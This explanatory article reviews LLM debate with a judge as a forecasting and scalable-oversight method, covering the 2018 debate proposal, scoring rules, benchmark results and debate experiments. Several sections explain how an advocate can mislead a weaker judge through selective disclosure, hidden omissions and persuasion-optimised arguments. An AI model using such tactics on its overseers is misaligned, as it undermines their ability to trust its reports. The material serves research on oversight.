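# LLM debate with a judge as a forecasting method

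## What the method is and what it has to beat

In LLM debate, as used for forecasting, two large language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a future event, and a judge, either another model or a person, reads the exchange and gives a probability. AI safety researchers first proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. In forecasting, the hope is that a judge who has read the best case for each answer will give a better probability than a model working alone.

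In an invented example, the question on 1 April is whether a city's new metro line will open to passengers before 1 July. The YES advocate, a model assigned to argue that it will, writes that test trains have run since February and that the mayor has announced an opening on 14 June. The NO advocate writes that the safety regulator has not yet issued a certificate and that the city's last three lines all opened at least four months late. The YES advocate replies that a single contractor caused two of those three delays and has no part in the new line. The NO advocate replies that the announced date leaves about two weeks of slack, less than any of the earlier lines needed. Neither advocate has to state a probability. The judge, which took no part in the debate, reads the exchange and gives one, say 30%.

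### Scoring the number

A single outcome, such as whether the line is open on 1 July, can't show whether 30% was a good forecast, so forecasters average their scores over many questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the line opens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it stays shut. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The same forecast scores −ln 0.3 = 1.204 if the line opens and −ln 0.7 = 0.357 if it stays shut. Lower is better on both. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 on Brier and 0.693 on log loss, so a method has to average below those scores to be useful.

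Leaderboards sometimes rescale these numbers. In March 2026, the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench adopted a "Brier Index". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50% on this index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. The rescaling doesn't change how forecasters rank.

The Brier score and log loss differ most at the extremes. A forecast of 1% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, just under the maximum of 1, and a log loss of 4.605. Log loss has no maximum, and a forecast of 0% for the same event would score infinity. A debate that makes its judge wrongly certain will therefore look much worse on log loss than on the Brier score.

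A forecaster does best on average under both rules by stating what they believe. Suppose the true chance is q and the forecaster states p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. If the true chance is 30%, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 30% and 0.25 for a forecast of 10%.

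A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance occur. Good calibration alone takes little skill. If 30% of the questions in a set resolve YES, a forecaster who says 30% for every question is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster splits the same questions into two equal groups, says 10% for one and 50% for the other, and is right about both frequencies. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.17. The improvement comes entirely from telling likely events from unlikely ones. Debate would have to help the judge do this to add anything beyond a correction for over- or underconfidence.

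### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea of debate before a judge in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. In their game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Because one agent's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

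The board game Go illustrates why judging a debate could be easier than finding the answer. A novice cannot tell whether a move by a superhuman program is good. But if a second copy of the program plays the strongest reply and the two copies play on to the end of the game, the novice only has to count the score. A full explanation of why the original move was good would cover an enormous tree of possible continuations. The novice sees only one path through that tree, but the path is evidence about the whole tree because strong players chose each step.

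Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical example. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some huge number, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must split her total into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. With some addition and one easy test, the judge settles a question that no one could settle by checking every number.

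The general result in "AI Safety via Debate" borrows from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with a limited (polynomial) amount of computing time who checks one proposed answer can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, the judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is believed to be far larger than NP. The paper calls this an analogy, since neither people nor trained models are perfect players.

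The method depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent on every point the opponent challenges, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. In the paper's example, two debaters see a photograph that the judge cannot see. The honest one says that a spot in it is a cat's green eye. The liar, who claims that the animal is a dog, has to call the spot a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it.

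"AI Safety via Debate" treats whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and offers little evidence of its own. In its experiment, two programs saw an entire image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed in turn. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier's accuracy was 59.4% with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% with six chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The gains were this large only when the liar had to name one false digit in advance and stick to it. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Because the debaters could not fake pixels, the experiment tested misleading selection of evidence but not fabrication.

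Forecasting debates differ from the debates Irving and colleagues proposed. Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers, even the same answer, so that neither had to lie. A forecasting debate assigns the sides, so one advocate must argue for the less likely outcome even when the evidence is lopsided. Irving and colleagues also meant debate mainly as a training method. Once the agents had learned to answer honestly, a user could take their opening answers and skip the argument. A forecaster who uses debate has to run and pay for the argument on every question.

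The largest change is that the judge has no final fact to check. Irving and colleagues remark that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The metro question is partly like this, because the judge can confirm that the regulator has issued no certificate, but no quotation or document shows what will happen in June. The halving trick normally ends at a fact that anyone can test, but here it ends at a disagreement about how much the missing certificate matters.

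The 2018 paper anticipates part of this problem. A debater can defeat a chain of deductions by refuting one step, but refuting one piece of evidence doesn't defeat a case built from many weak pieces, because the others still count. The paper suggests having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence. It adds that people often judge probabilistic arguments badly and that only experiments could show whether such debates work.

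Randomness creates another problem for debate. If each step of a process is partly random, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. A detailed scenario about the future can mislead in the same way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols that can handle randomness in the AI systems under examination. They also require the honest debater to simulate a system for only a polynomial number of steps, rather than the exponential number originally assumed. The theorem applies only to computations that someone can specify exactly, so it doesn't cover real-world events such as the opening of a metro line.

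### Debate, consultancy, deliberation and aggregation

Researchers combine models in several ways that are easy to confuse with debate.

| Procedure | What the models do | Where the final probability comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two advocates argue YES and NO | A judge who took no part |
| Consultancy | One model argues one assigned answer | A judge who reads only that side |
| Deliberation | Several forecasters read each other's forecasts and reasons, then revise their own; nobody has an assigned side | The revised forecasts |
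| Aggregation | Several forecasters answer independently | A formula such as the median |

Consultancy, in which the judge reads only one advocate, is the natural control condition for debate. A judge may forecast better after a debate only because it supplied two pages of relevant facts. If a judge improves just as much after consultancy, the opposition between the advocates contributed nothing. Aggregation controls for the number of model calls. Even a one-round debate needs three calls, two for the advocates and one for the judge, and the same number could produce three independent forecasts and their median.

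Deliberation causes the most confusion because researchers also call it "debate". Du, Li and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They gave a question to several copies of one language model, showed each copy the others' answers, asked it for an updated answer, and repeated the step. The copies don't defend assigned positions, and there is no outside judge. The aim is for the copies to agree on an answer, which they nearly always did.

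A single copy of a ChatGPT model answered 67.0% of arithmetic problems correctly, a majority vote among copies reached 69.0%, and three copies deliberating over two rounds reached 81.8%. On school mathematics problems, the corresponding figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, but the margins of error were about 4 points each, so the advantage over voting is doubtful. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still arrived at the right one, which a vote could not have done. They described the models as rather "agreeable" and found that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer exchanges and better final answers.

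All of these tasks had an answer that someone could check at once, and none asked for a probability. We can learn little from the results about forecasting and nothing about opposed advocates before a judge. The looser use of "debate" has spread anyway. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes forecasting systems whose models divide up a question and then "debate among themselves", which is deliberation. Most direct tests on forecasting questions also study deliberation, so a reader who sees a headline that debate improves forecasts, or fails to, needs to check whether the study assigned sides and used a separate judge.

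### How well AI systems already forecast

Debate has to beat the forecasts models make without it, which have improved quickly. The most useful ongoing comparison is FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which AI systems ("bots") and professional human forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. This rules out leakage, where a model has already seen how a question turned out.

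The comparison uses a head-to-head score. On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. This equals 100 times the difference between the two teams' log losses. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team averaged −20.03, which on yes/no questions corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

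Most of that gap had closed by spring 2026. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −1.25 against the professionals over 99 questions (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). The interval includes zero, so the professionals' lead could be luck, but it also includes a professional lead of nearly five points and does not establish a tie. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots stayed close because many of their wins were larger. On the 63 yes/no questions, the type that suits a debate between a YES and a NO advocate, the bots trailed by slightly more, at −2.51.

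The summer 2026 round was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the bot team, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than nine times in ten. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still hold the top four places on a joint leaderboard, and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

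These team scores already reflect aggregation and deliberation. The bot team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of ten bots, which the organisers picked for their results on other questions. The professionals' forecast is also a median, but they could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments first. The choice of which forecasts to aggregate matters a good deal. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Beating one model with one prompt is therefore a low standard for debate, since the median of a few good bots now roughly matches professionals who confer.

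Other evidence points the same way but is more disputable. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical extrapolation, which it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this outdated baseline. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without their usual discussion and updating, and that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are fair. The first two don't apply to FutureEval,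 where the human forecasts are fresh and the professionals can confer. In September a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public, for the first time, though Hindustan Times notes that the contest's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

All of this concerns ordinary questions about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI systems were worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs.

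On ForecastBench, the best model's difficulty-adjusted Brier score fell from 0.117 to 0.102 between models about a year apart, according to an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. A debate that lowered a judge's Brier score by 0.015 would therefore match roughly a year of model progress at that pace, but detecting a difference that small takes a great many questions.

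## How opposed arguments could improve a probability

A debate can improve a forecast only if the judge learns something about the outcome from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, shows how much the judge's probability should change. It also shows how a single advocate can mislead a judge without lying, and what an opponent can do about it.

### The judge's arithmetic

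Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The judge multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is the probability of that evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't. A likelihood ratio of 3 turns odds of 0.43 into 1.29, a probability of 56%. Natural logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of 30% are −0.85, the logarithm of 3 is 1.10, and their sum, 0.25, is the log-odds of 56%. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm and lowers the probability, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

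Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply this rule to a judge who reads two debaters, A and B:

Λ = Λ₀ + l_A + l_B

Here Λ₀ is the judge's log-odds before the debate, which combine the prior with whatever else the judge already knows. l_A and l_B are the log likelihood ratios of the two debaters' messages, given that knowledge. If both debaters cite the same news report, the judge has to count it only once, so l_B should also be conditional on A's message.

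Debate can improve the judge's probability only if the messages M carry information about the outcome Y beyond what the judge already had, X₀. Chen and colleagues write this as I(Y; M | X₀) > 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the advocates are just as likely to write a given message whether or not the event will happen, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should ignore it, however well written it is.

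### One favourable document out of ten

Suppose the prior is 30% and ten documents bear on the question. Each document independently looks favourable to YES with probability 0.3 if the event will happen and 0.1 if it won't. The YES advocate shows the judge one favourable document. A naive judge treats it as a random draw, with a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and raises the probability to 56%.

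But the advocate searched all ten documents and would have shown a favourable one if it had found any, so the judge has learned only that at least one of the ten is favourable. The probability of that is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.972 if the event will happen and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651 if it won't. The ratio is 1.49, so a judge who knows about the search should raise its probability only to 39%.

The NO advocate then shows that the other nine documents are unfavourable. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, so the combined ratio for all ten documents is 3 × 0.78⁹, or about 0.31. The correct probability is therefore 12%, well below the prior. The YES advocate's document was genuine, but ten documents typically include three favourable ones if the event will happen and only one if it won't.

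An opponent who shows only one unfavourable document helps much less. A judge who takes one document from each side at face value multiplies 3 by 0.78 and gets exactly 50%. Giving both sides equal time makes the evidence look evenly split when it is actually nine to one.

| What the judge has learned | Likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 30% |
| One favourable document, taken as a random draw | 3 | 56% |
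| One from each side, taken as random draws | 2.33 | 50% |
| At least one of ten is favourable | 1.49 | 39% |
| Exactly one of ten is favourable | 0.31 | 12% |

The effect on scores is large. Over many questions like this one, a judge who ignores the advocates and always says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.210. A naive judge who hears only the YES advocate, and stays at 30% when the advocate has no favourable document to show, scores worse, at 0.226. A judge who accounts for the advocate having searched for favourable documents scores 0.186, and one who learns the full count of them scores 0.121. All but the first judge know the values 0.3 and 0.1, which a real judge would have to guess.

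The judge who allows for the search ends at 39% if the advocate produces a document and at 3% if not. If asked for a yes or no, this judge answers NO in both cases and is wrong 30% of the time, the same as before. Chen and colleagues score their judge on such verdicts, so their claim that any information makes the verdicts more accurate is too strong. A similar claim does hold for probabilities. If the judge updates correctly, any information about the outcome improves both the Brier score and log loss on average, and the expected log loss falls by exactly the mutual information between the evidence and the outcome.

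Advocates can also hide how much they searched. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses senders who can leave data out when the receiver can't tell how much they saw. The sender's best strategy is roughly to claim a more favourable state of the world than the true one and show a selection of data that resembles what that state would produce. An advocate who holds thirty documents, three of them favourable, could show those three with seven unfavourable ones and present them as the whole file. The judge would then estimate a 67% probability, when all thirty documents justify about 1%. The ten documents don't reveal the omission, so an opponent can expose it by having found the other twenty, but not by examining only what the judge has seen.

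### Why not just give the judge the evidence?

A judge who read all ten documents would reach 12% without any debate. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves a general version of this for agents who each hold private information. Whether the agents average their forecasts or exchange opinions and update, the result is a "garbling" of their pooled evidence, a copy with some of the information blurred or lost. A perfect reasoner could always do at least as well with the pooled evidence itself. The proof is about aggregation and deliberation, but it also applies to debate, because advocates can draw only on the evidence they have.

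The case for debate therefore rests on the judge's limits. The judge may lack the evidence, have too much of it to read, or read it and miss what follows from it. In the metro example, the contract showing that the troublesome contractor has no part in the new line may have been in the judge's file all along. A real judge might still learn from an advocate who pointed it out, though a perfect reasoner would not. X₀ is best understood as what the judge has taken into account. Experiments on questions with known answers roughly fit this account. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they favour debate when the debaters can read a text hidden from the judge, and their results are inconsistent when the debaters can't.

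Arguments can also reveal whether forecasters are relying on the same information, which a formula for combining their forecasts can't. Suppose two forecasters start from 30%, each finds one favourable document from the example, and each says 56%. That is the right answer if they read the same document, but if they read different ones, the likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 = 9 and the right answer is 79%. The median is 56% in both cases. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work that makes this point about prediction markets, where people's beliefs draw on overlapping sources, so their probabilities alone don't reveal which information they share and which is new.

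### The argument that exchange changes nothing

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Debate or Vote*. They study several copies of one model that deliberate, with a majority vote on their final answers. They prove that, under certain assumptions, deliberation does not change any copy's expected belief in the correct answer.

In this model, an agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose each of three agents starts with three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer with probability 60%. Every agent then adds a mark for each answer the group gave, including its own. If all three answered correctly, each agent's tally becomes six to two and its belief in the right answer rises to 75%. If all three were wrong, the tally becomes three to five and the belief falls to 37.5%. On average 1.8 of the three answers are right, so the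 expected belief is (3 + 1.8)/(5 + 3), which is still 60%. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Deliberation in this model can change beliefs a lot, but on average it doesn't move them towards the truth.

Voting does help in the same model. If each agent is even slightly more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of independent agents grows.

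The experiments mostly support this. In tests with five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 72.1% for a single copy, 73.8% for the best form of deliberation and 76.9% for a vote without any exchange. Nearly all of the vote's lead came from simple arithmetic problems, and without them both methods score about 73%. Choi and colleagues also report that the copies' average accuracy stayed "essentially flat" from round to round. It stayed at 80% on medical questions but fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds on formal logic, where deliberation seems to have done harm.

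Two of the theorem's assumptions matter here. First, the agents whose answers an agent sees must, on average, believe in the right answer as strongly as that agent does. This is automatically true when all the agents are identical and see everyone's answers. Second, agents must learn only from how many others gave each answer, not from their reasons, so a correct answer backed by a decisive document counts for no more than a guess.

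Private evidence breaks the assumption of equal beliefs, because an agent who has read a document that the others lack will usually believe something different. Differing beliefs alone aren't enough to raise the expected belief in the truth. Choi and colleagues extend their result to groups with differing beliefs and find that the group's combined belief is still a martingale if all agents see one another and carry equal weight. The expected belief in the truth can rise if agents also share the evidence itself and others weigh it, which breaks the counting assumption too. In the ten-document example, a judge who learns the full count still says 30% on average, as any calibrated judge must. But the average probability this judge gives to what happens, which the theorem holds fixed under its assumptions, rises from 58% to 76%.

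The theorem doesn't cover a separate judge, because the judge gives no answer for the others to count and need not share their beliefs. That doesn't guarantee that debate will improve the judge's probability. When sides are assigned, the count is always one against one, so the judge learns nothing from it. Any improvement depends on what the advocates write and whether the judge can weigh it.

Later work also finds that deliberation helps when something in the exchange is correlated with the correct answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the correct answer tends to rise if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) finds the same effect when agents' private criticism of the discussion favours the correct answer. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), one small model behaved much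 as the theorem predicts, while another stayed ahead of voting from round to round. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the theorem with one by Hu and colleagues (2025), who prove that exchange can beat a majority vote under different conditions. The two theorems are compatible, but neither covers opposed advocates before a judge.

### Forecasts don't have a side that is right

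Choi and colleagues also tested an ideal version of deliberation in which any agent that reached the correct answer kept it. Average accuracy was 82.9% after five rounds, compared with 70.8% for ordinary deliberation. This version requires someone who knows the correct answer, and nobody knows it when a forecast is made.

When a question has a known answer, one debater defends the truth and the other eventually has to misstate or hide something. In a forecasting debate, both can be truthful throughout. If the question is whether a metro line will open by a given date, one debater can point out that test trains are running and the other that the line still has no safety certificate, and neither fact refutes the other. Even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, that only helps the judge identify false statements about the evidence. It doesn't help the judge decide how much weight to give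 true ones.

The judge's target also differs. On a question with a known answer, the judge should be as close as possible to certain of the right option. In forecasting, the right probability may be 70%, which neither advocate argues for. If the advocates persuade the judge to say 99%, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.210 to 0.294. The 99% forecast still scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. In the other 30% of cases, the event doesn't happen even though 70% was a good forecast.

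### Paying advocates to win

The simplest way to train or select advocates is to reward them for winning. In Chen and colleagues' model of competitive debate, each debater's reward is the probability that the judge picks its side. This reward is available as soon as the judge finishes reading.

Debaters are rewarded for moving the judge, whether or not the evidence warrants it. Suppose the right probability is 70% and the judge is already there. A YES advocate gains by pushing the judge to 90%, but this worsens the judge's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25. Only the opponent can prevent this, and could fail to if the advocate's argument is too tangled to answer.

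Chen and colleagues prove that this incentive does not guarantee that the judge learns anything from the debate. In the worst case, the judge expects empty messages and ignores them, so neither advocate gains by writing informative ones and both may send empty ones. The judge then does no better than without the debate. Economists call such a game cheap talk, because anyone can claim anything without penalty. Chen and colleagues stress that better equilibria can exist and that other researchers have found debates that informed the judge.

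The worst case is less worrying when the judge can check the evidence. In the ten-document example, a NO advocate who cares only about winning has a strong incentive to produce the nine unfavourable documents, because they lower the judge's probability from 39% to 12%. Competition therefore gives the judge the full count, as long as the advocate has access to the documents and room to present them. The case for rewarding wins is strongest under these conditions.

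Rewarding advocates for the judge's accuracy gives them a reason to stop arguing, because a debater assigned the wrong answer may concede. Accuracy then looks high although the arguments have not improved. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) therefore advises developers to optimise debaters for their win rate across both sides. *AI safety via market making* proposes a related game, in which one model predicts what a person will finally think and another is rewarded for moving the person's view as far from that prediction as possible, not for making it more accurate.

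### Paying advocates for movement toward the outcome

The economist Robin Hanson's scoring rule for prediction markets offers an alternative. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a shared forecast that each forecaster may revise in turn. Once the outcome is known, each is paid the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, so nobody is paid twice for the same information. In a debate, the rule would reward each advocate for how much the judge's forecast improved after its turn. For example, the YES advocate might move the judge from 30% to 45%, and the NO advocate might then move the judge to 25%. If the metro line stays shut, the YES advocate loses 0.1125 Brier points and the NO advocate gains 0.14.

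Similarly, Chen and colleagues recommend rewarding a debater for the information its message adds. If the judge updates correctly and log loss replaces the Brier score, the expected reward for a message equals that information. So far they have only prompted models to collaborate with this aim, and they leave training with such a reward to future work. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for collaboration on questions with known answers. Judges were 62.1% accurate after collaboration and 49.2% accurate after standard debate.

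The drawback is that advocates lose their reason to argue opposite sides. If a NO advocate thinks the event is 90% likely and the judge's estimate is 70%, the advocate now earns most by arguing for YES. Hossain and colleagues propose a market with no assigned sides, where traders can submit evidence as well as probabilities. They prove that, for events with an observable outcome, a trader does best by disclosing all their evidence and stating their honest belief. The proof assumes that traders can withhold evidence but not fake it, and that a separate process checks what they submit.

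The larger problem is noise in the reward. Suppose an advocate moves the judge from 30% to 40%, and 40% is exactly right. If the event happens, the judge's Brier score improves by 0.13, and if it doesn't, the score worsens by 0.07. The average gain is 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The advocate is therefore penalized 60% of the time despite having done a perfect job, and it would take about 380 such debates for the average reward to be two standard errors above zero. If the helpful move were five points instead of ten, it would take nearly four times as many.

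The outcome also arrives late and applies to the whole debate. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that a yes/no resolution reveals little about which step of a forecaster's work helped, and *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) warns that rewards based only on outcomes may reinforce shortcuts. Researchers have still trained single forecasters on outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the negative Brier score on real events as the reward and reports improvement over eight days of training. The forecasters in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) learned from about 100,000 past questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, and the best system reached a Brier score of 0.190. Debaters would probably need a similar amount of data, and every question would require a full debate.

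A substitute for the outcome can reduce the noise. Xu and colleagues point to market prices, which supply many targets before a question resolves but may reflect thin trading or herding. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) pay forecasters according to how well they predict a later forecast by someone with more information. In a debate, the later forecast could come from a second judge who has read the full transcript and checked the sources. If the second judge said 40%, the advocate in the example would receive its 0.01 every time. But advocates who misled both judges would be rewarded for it.

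## What debate does for judges when the answer is known

The hope that debate could improve forecasts comes mostly from experiments on questions with known answers, such as what happens in a short story or whether a program works. Researchers can score the judge's answers immediately, usually by accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. A judge who guesses between two options is right about half the time.

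### Judges who could not read the story

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates did not help judges on a reading test in 2022. Debate first clearly helped judges a year later, in a study with human debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, each with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. For each question, two debaters read the story and argued for one answer each. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. The judge, also a person, saw only their arguments and short extracts from the story that the software had verified. In the consultancy control, a single consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time, and had twice as much space per round as a debater.

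Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so judges were not simply reading the story through the quotes. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story has a strong incentive to quote that evidence. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months into the experiment, when the group of debaters had partly changed.

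Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared earlier in the debate, compared with 3% for people.

The judges in this experiment also stated probabilities, which makes it closer to forecasting than most others. Michael and colleagues scored them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, and judges in the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. Judges of human consultancy averaged below −1 even without the penalty for extra rounds. They picked the right answer three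 times in four, but scored worse than if they had always said 50%, because some of them were confidently wrong. High accuracy in the experiments below therefore doesn't guarantee a good Brier score or log loss.

In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported success with language models as debaters. The questions came from the same collection of stories, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Debates ran for three rounds. The GPT-4-Turbo debaters wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story chose the most persuasive one.

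| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. In debate, choosing the best of many drafts helped the model with the right answer more than its opponent, but in consultancy it helped the wrong side more. These results are the evidence behind the advice to optimise debaters for winning. They may not carry over to forecasting, where the side with the better quotations at the time of the debate can still turn out to be wrong.

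Most of the benefit to the judge came from the quotations. When the debaters could argue but not use the quotation tool, the judge's accuracy fell. When they could only quote, it rose above the level reached with both quotations and arguments, because the arguments helped the wrong side. A model judge that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed only about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing and having the text.

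### When nothing is hidden

Hiding the story from the judge is an artificial handicap. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge that sees everything the debaters see but is less capable. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. They hid an article from the judge in three tasks and nothing in the other six, which covered general knowledge, science, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

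Debate generally beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Letting the judge answer alone is a stronger baseline. When the article was hidden, debate beat that too for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. The judges still did best when they could read the article.

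On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, did better after debate than alone (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B did worse after debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. This may mean that debate helps when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. The support for this is thin, because only two of the judges fall in that range and only one of them improved significantly.

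The error analysis suggests that the judge was often at fault, rather than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's case.

Kenton and colleagues also tested models arguing for the answer they preferred, which is closer to how people use AI systems. On the hidden-article tasks, that answer was right 88% of the time. With no opponent, judges tended to accept it whether it was right or wrong. An opponent helped them catch many more of the wrong answers but also led them to reject more of the right ones. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent. A forecaster who asks a good model for its view and then asks another to argue against it risks the same loss of accuracy.

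### Which judges gain from a critic

The first 2026 results, which Elasky and Nakasako reported in February, were discouraging. They tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles, using GPT-5-mini as the debater and the weaker GPT-5-nano as the judge, as well as a similar pair of Qwen models. The debaters chose their own answers. In half of the comparisons, two debaters each offered a solution, and the judge could accept both or reject both. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments worked as well or better in nearly every case.

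The judge's main error was accepting wrong solutions. On programming problems with two GPT-5-mini debaters, it accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, it reached the correct verdict 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that two confident debaters answering each other's objections led the judge to conclude that one of them must be right. That exact mistake can't happen on a yes/no forecasting question, because one side is always right. But two advocates with equally poor evidence might persuade a judge that the question is better understood than it is.

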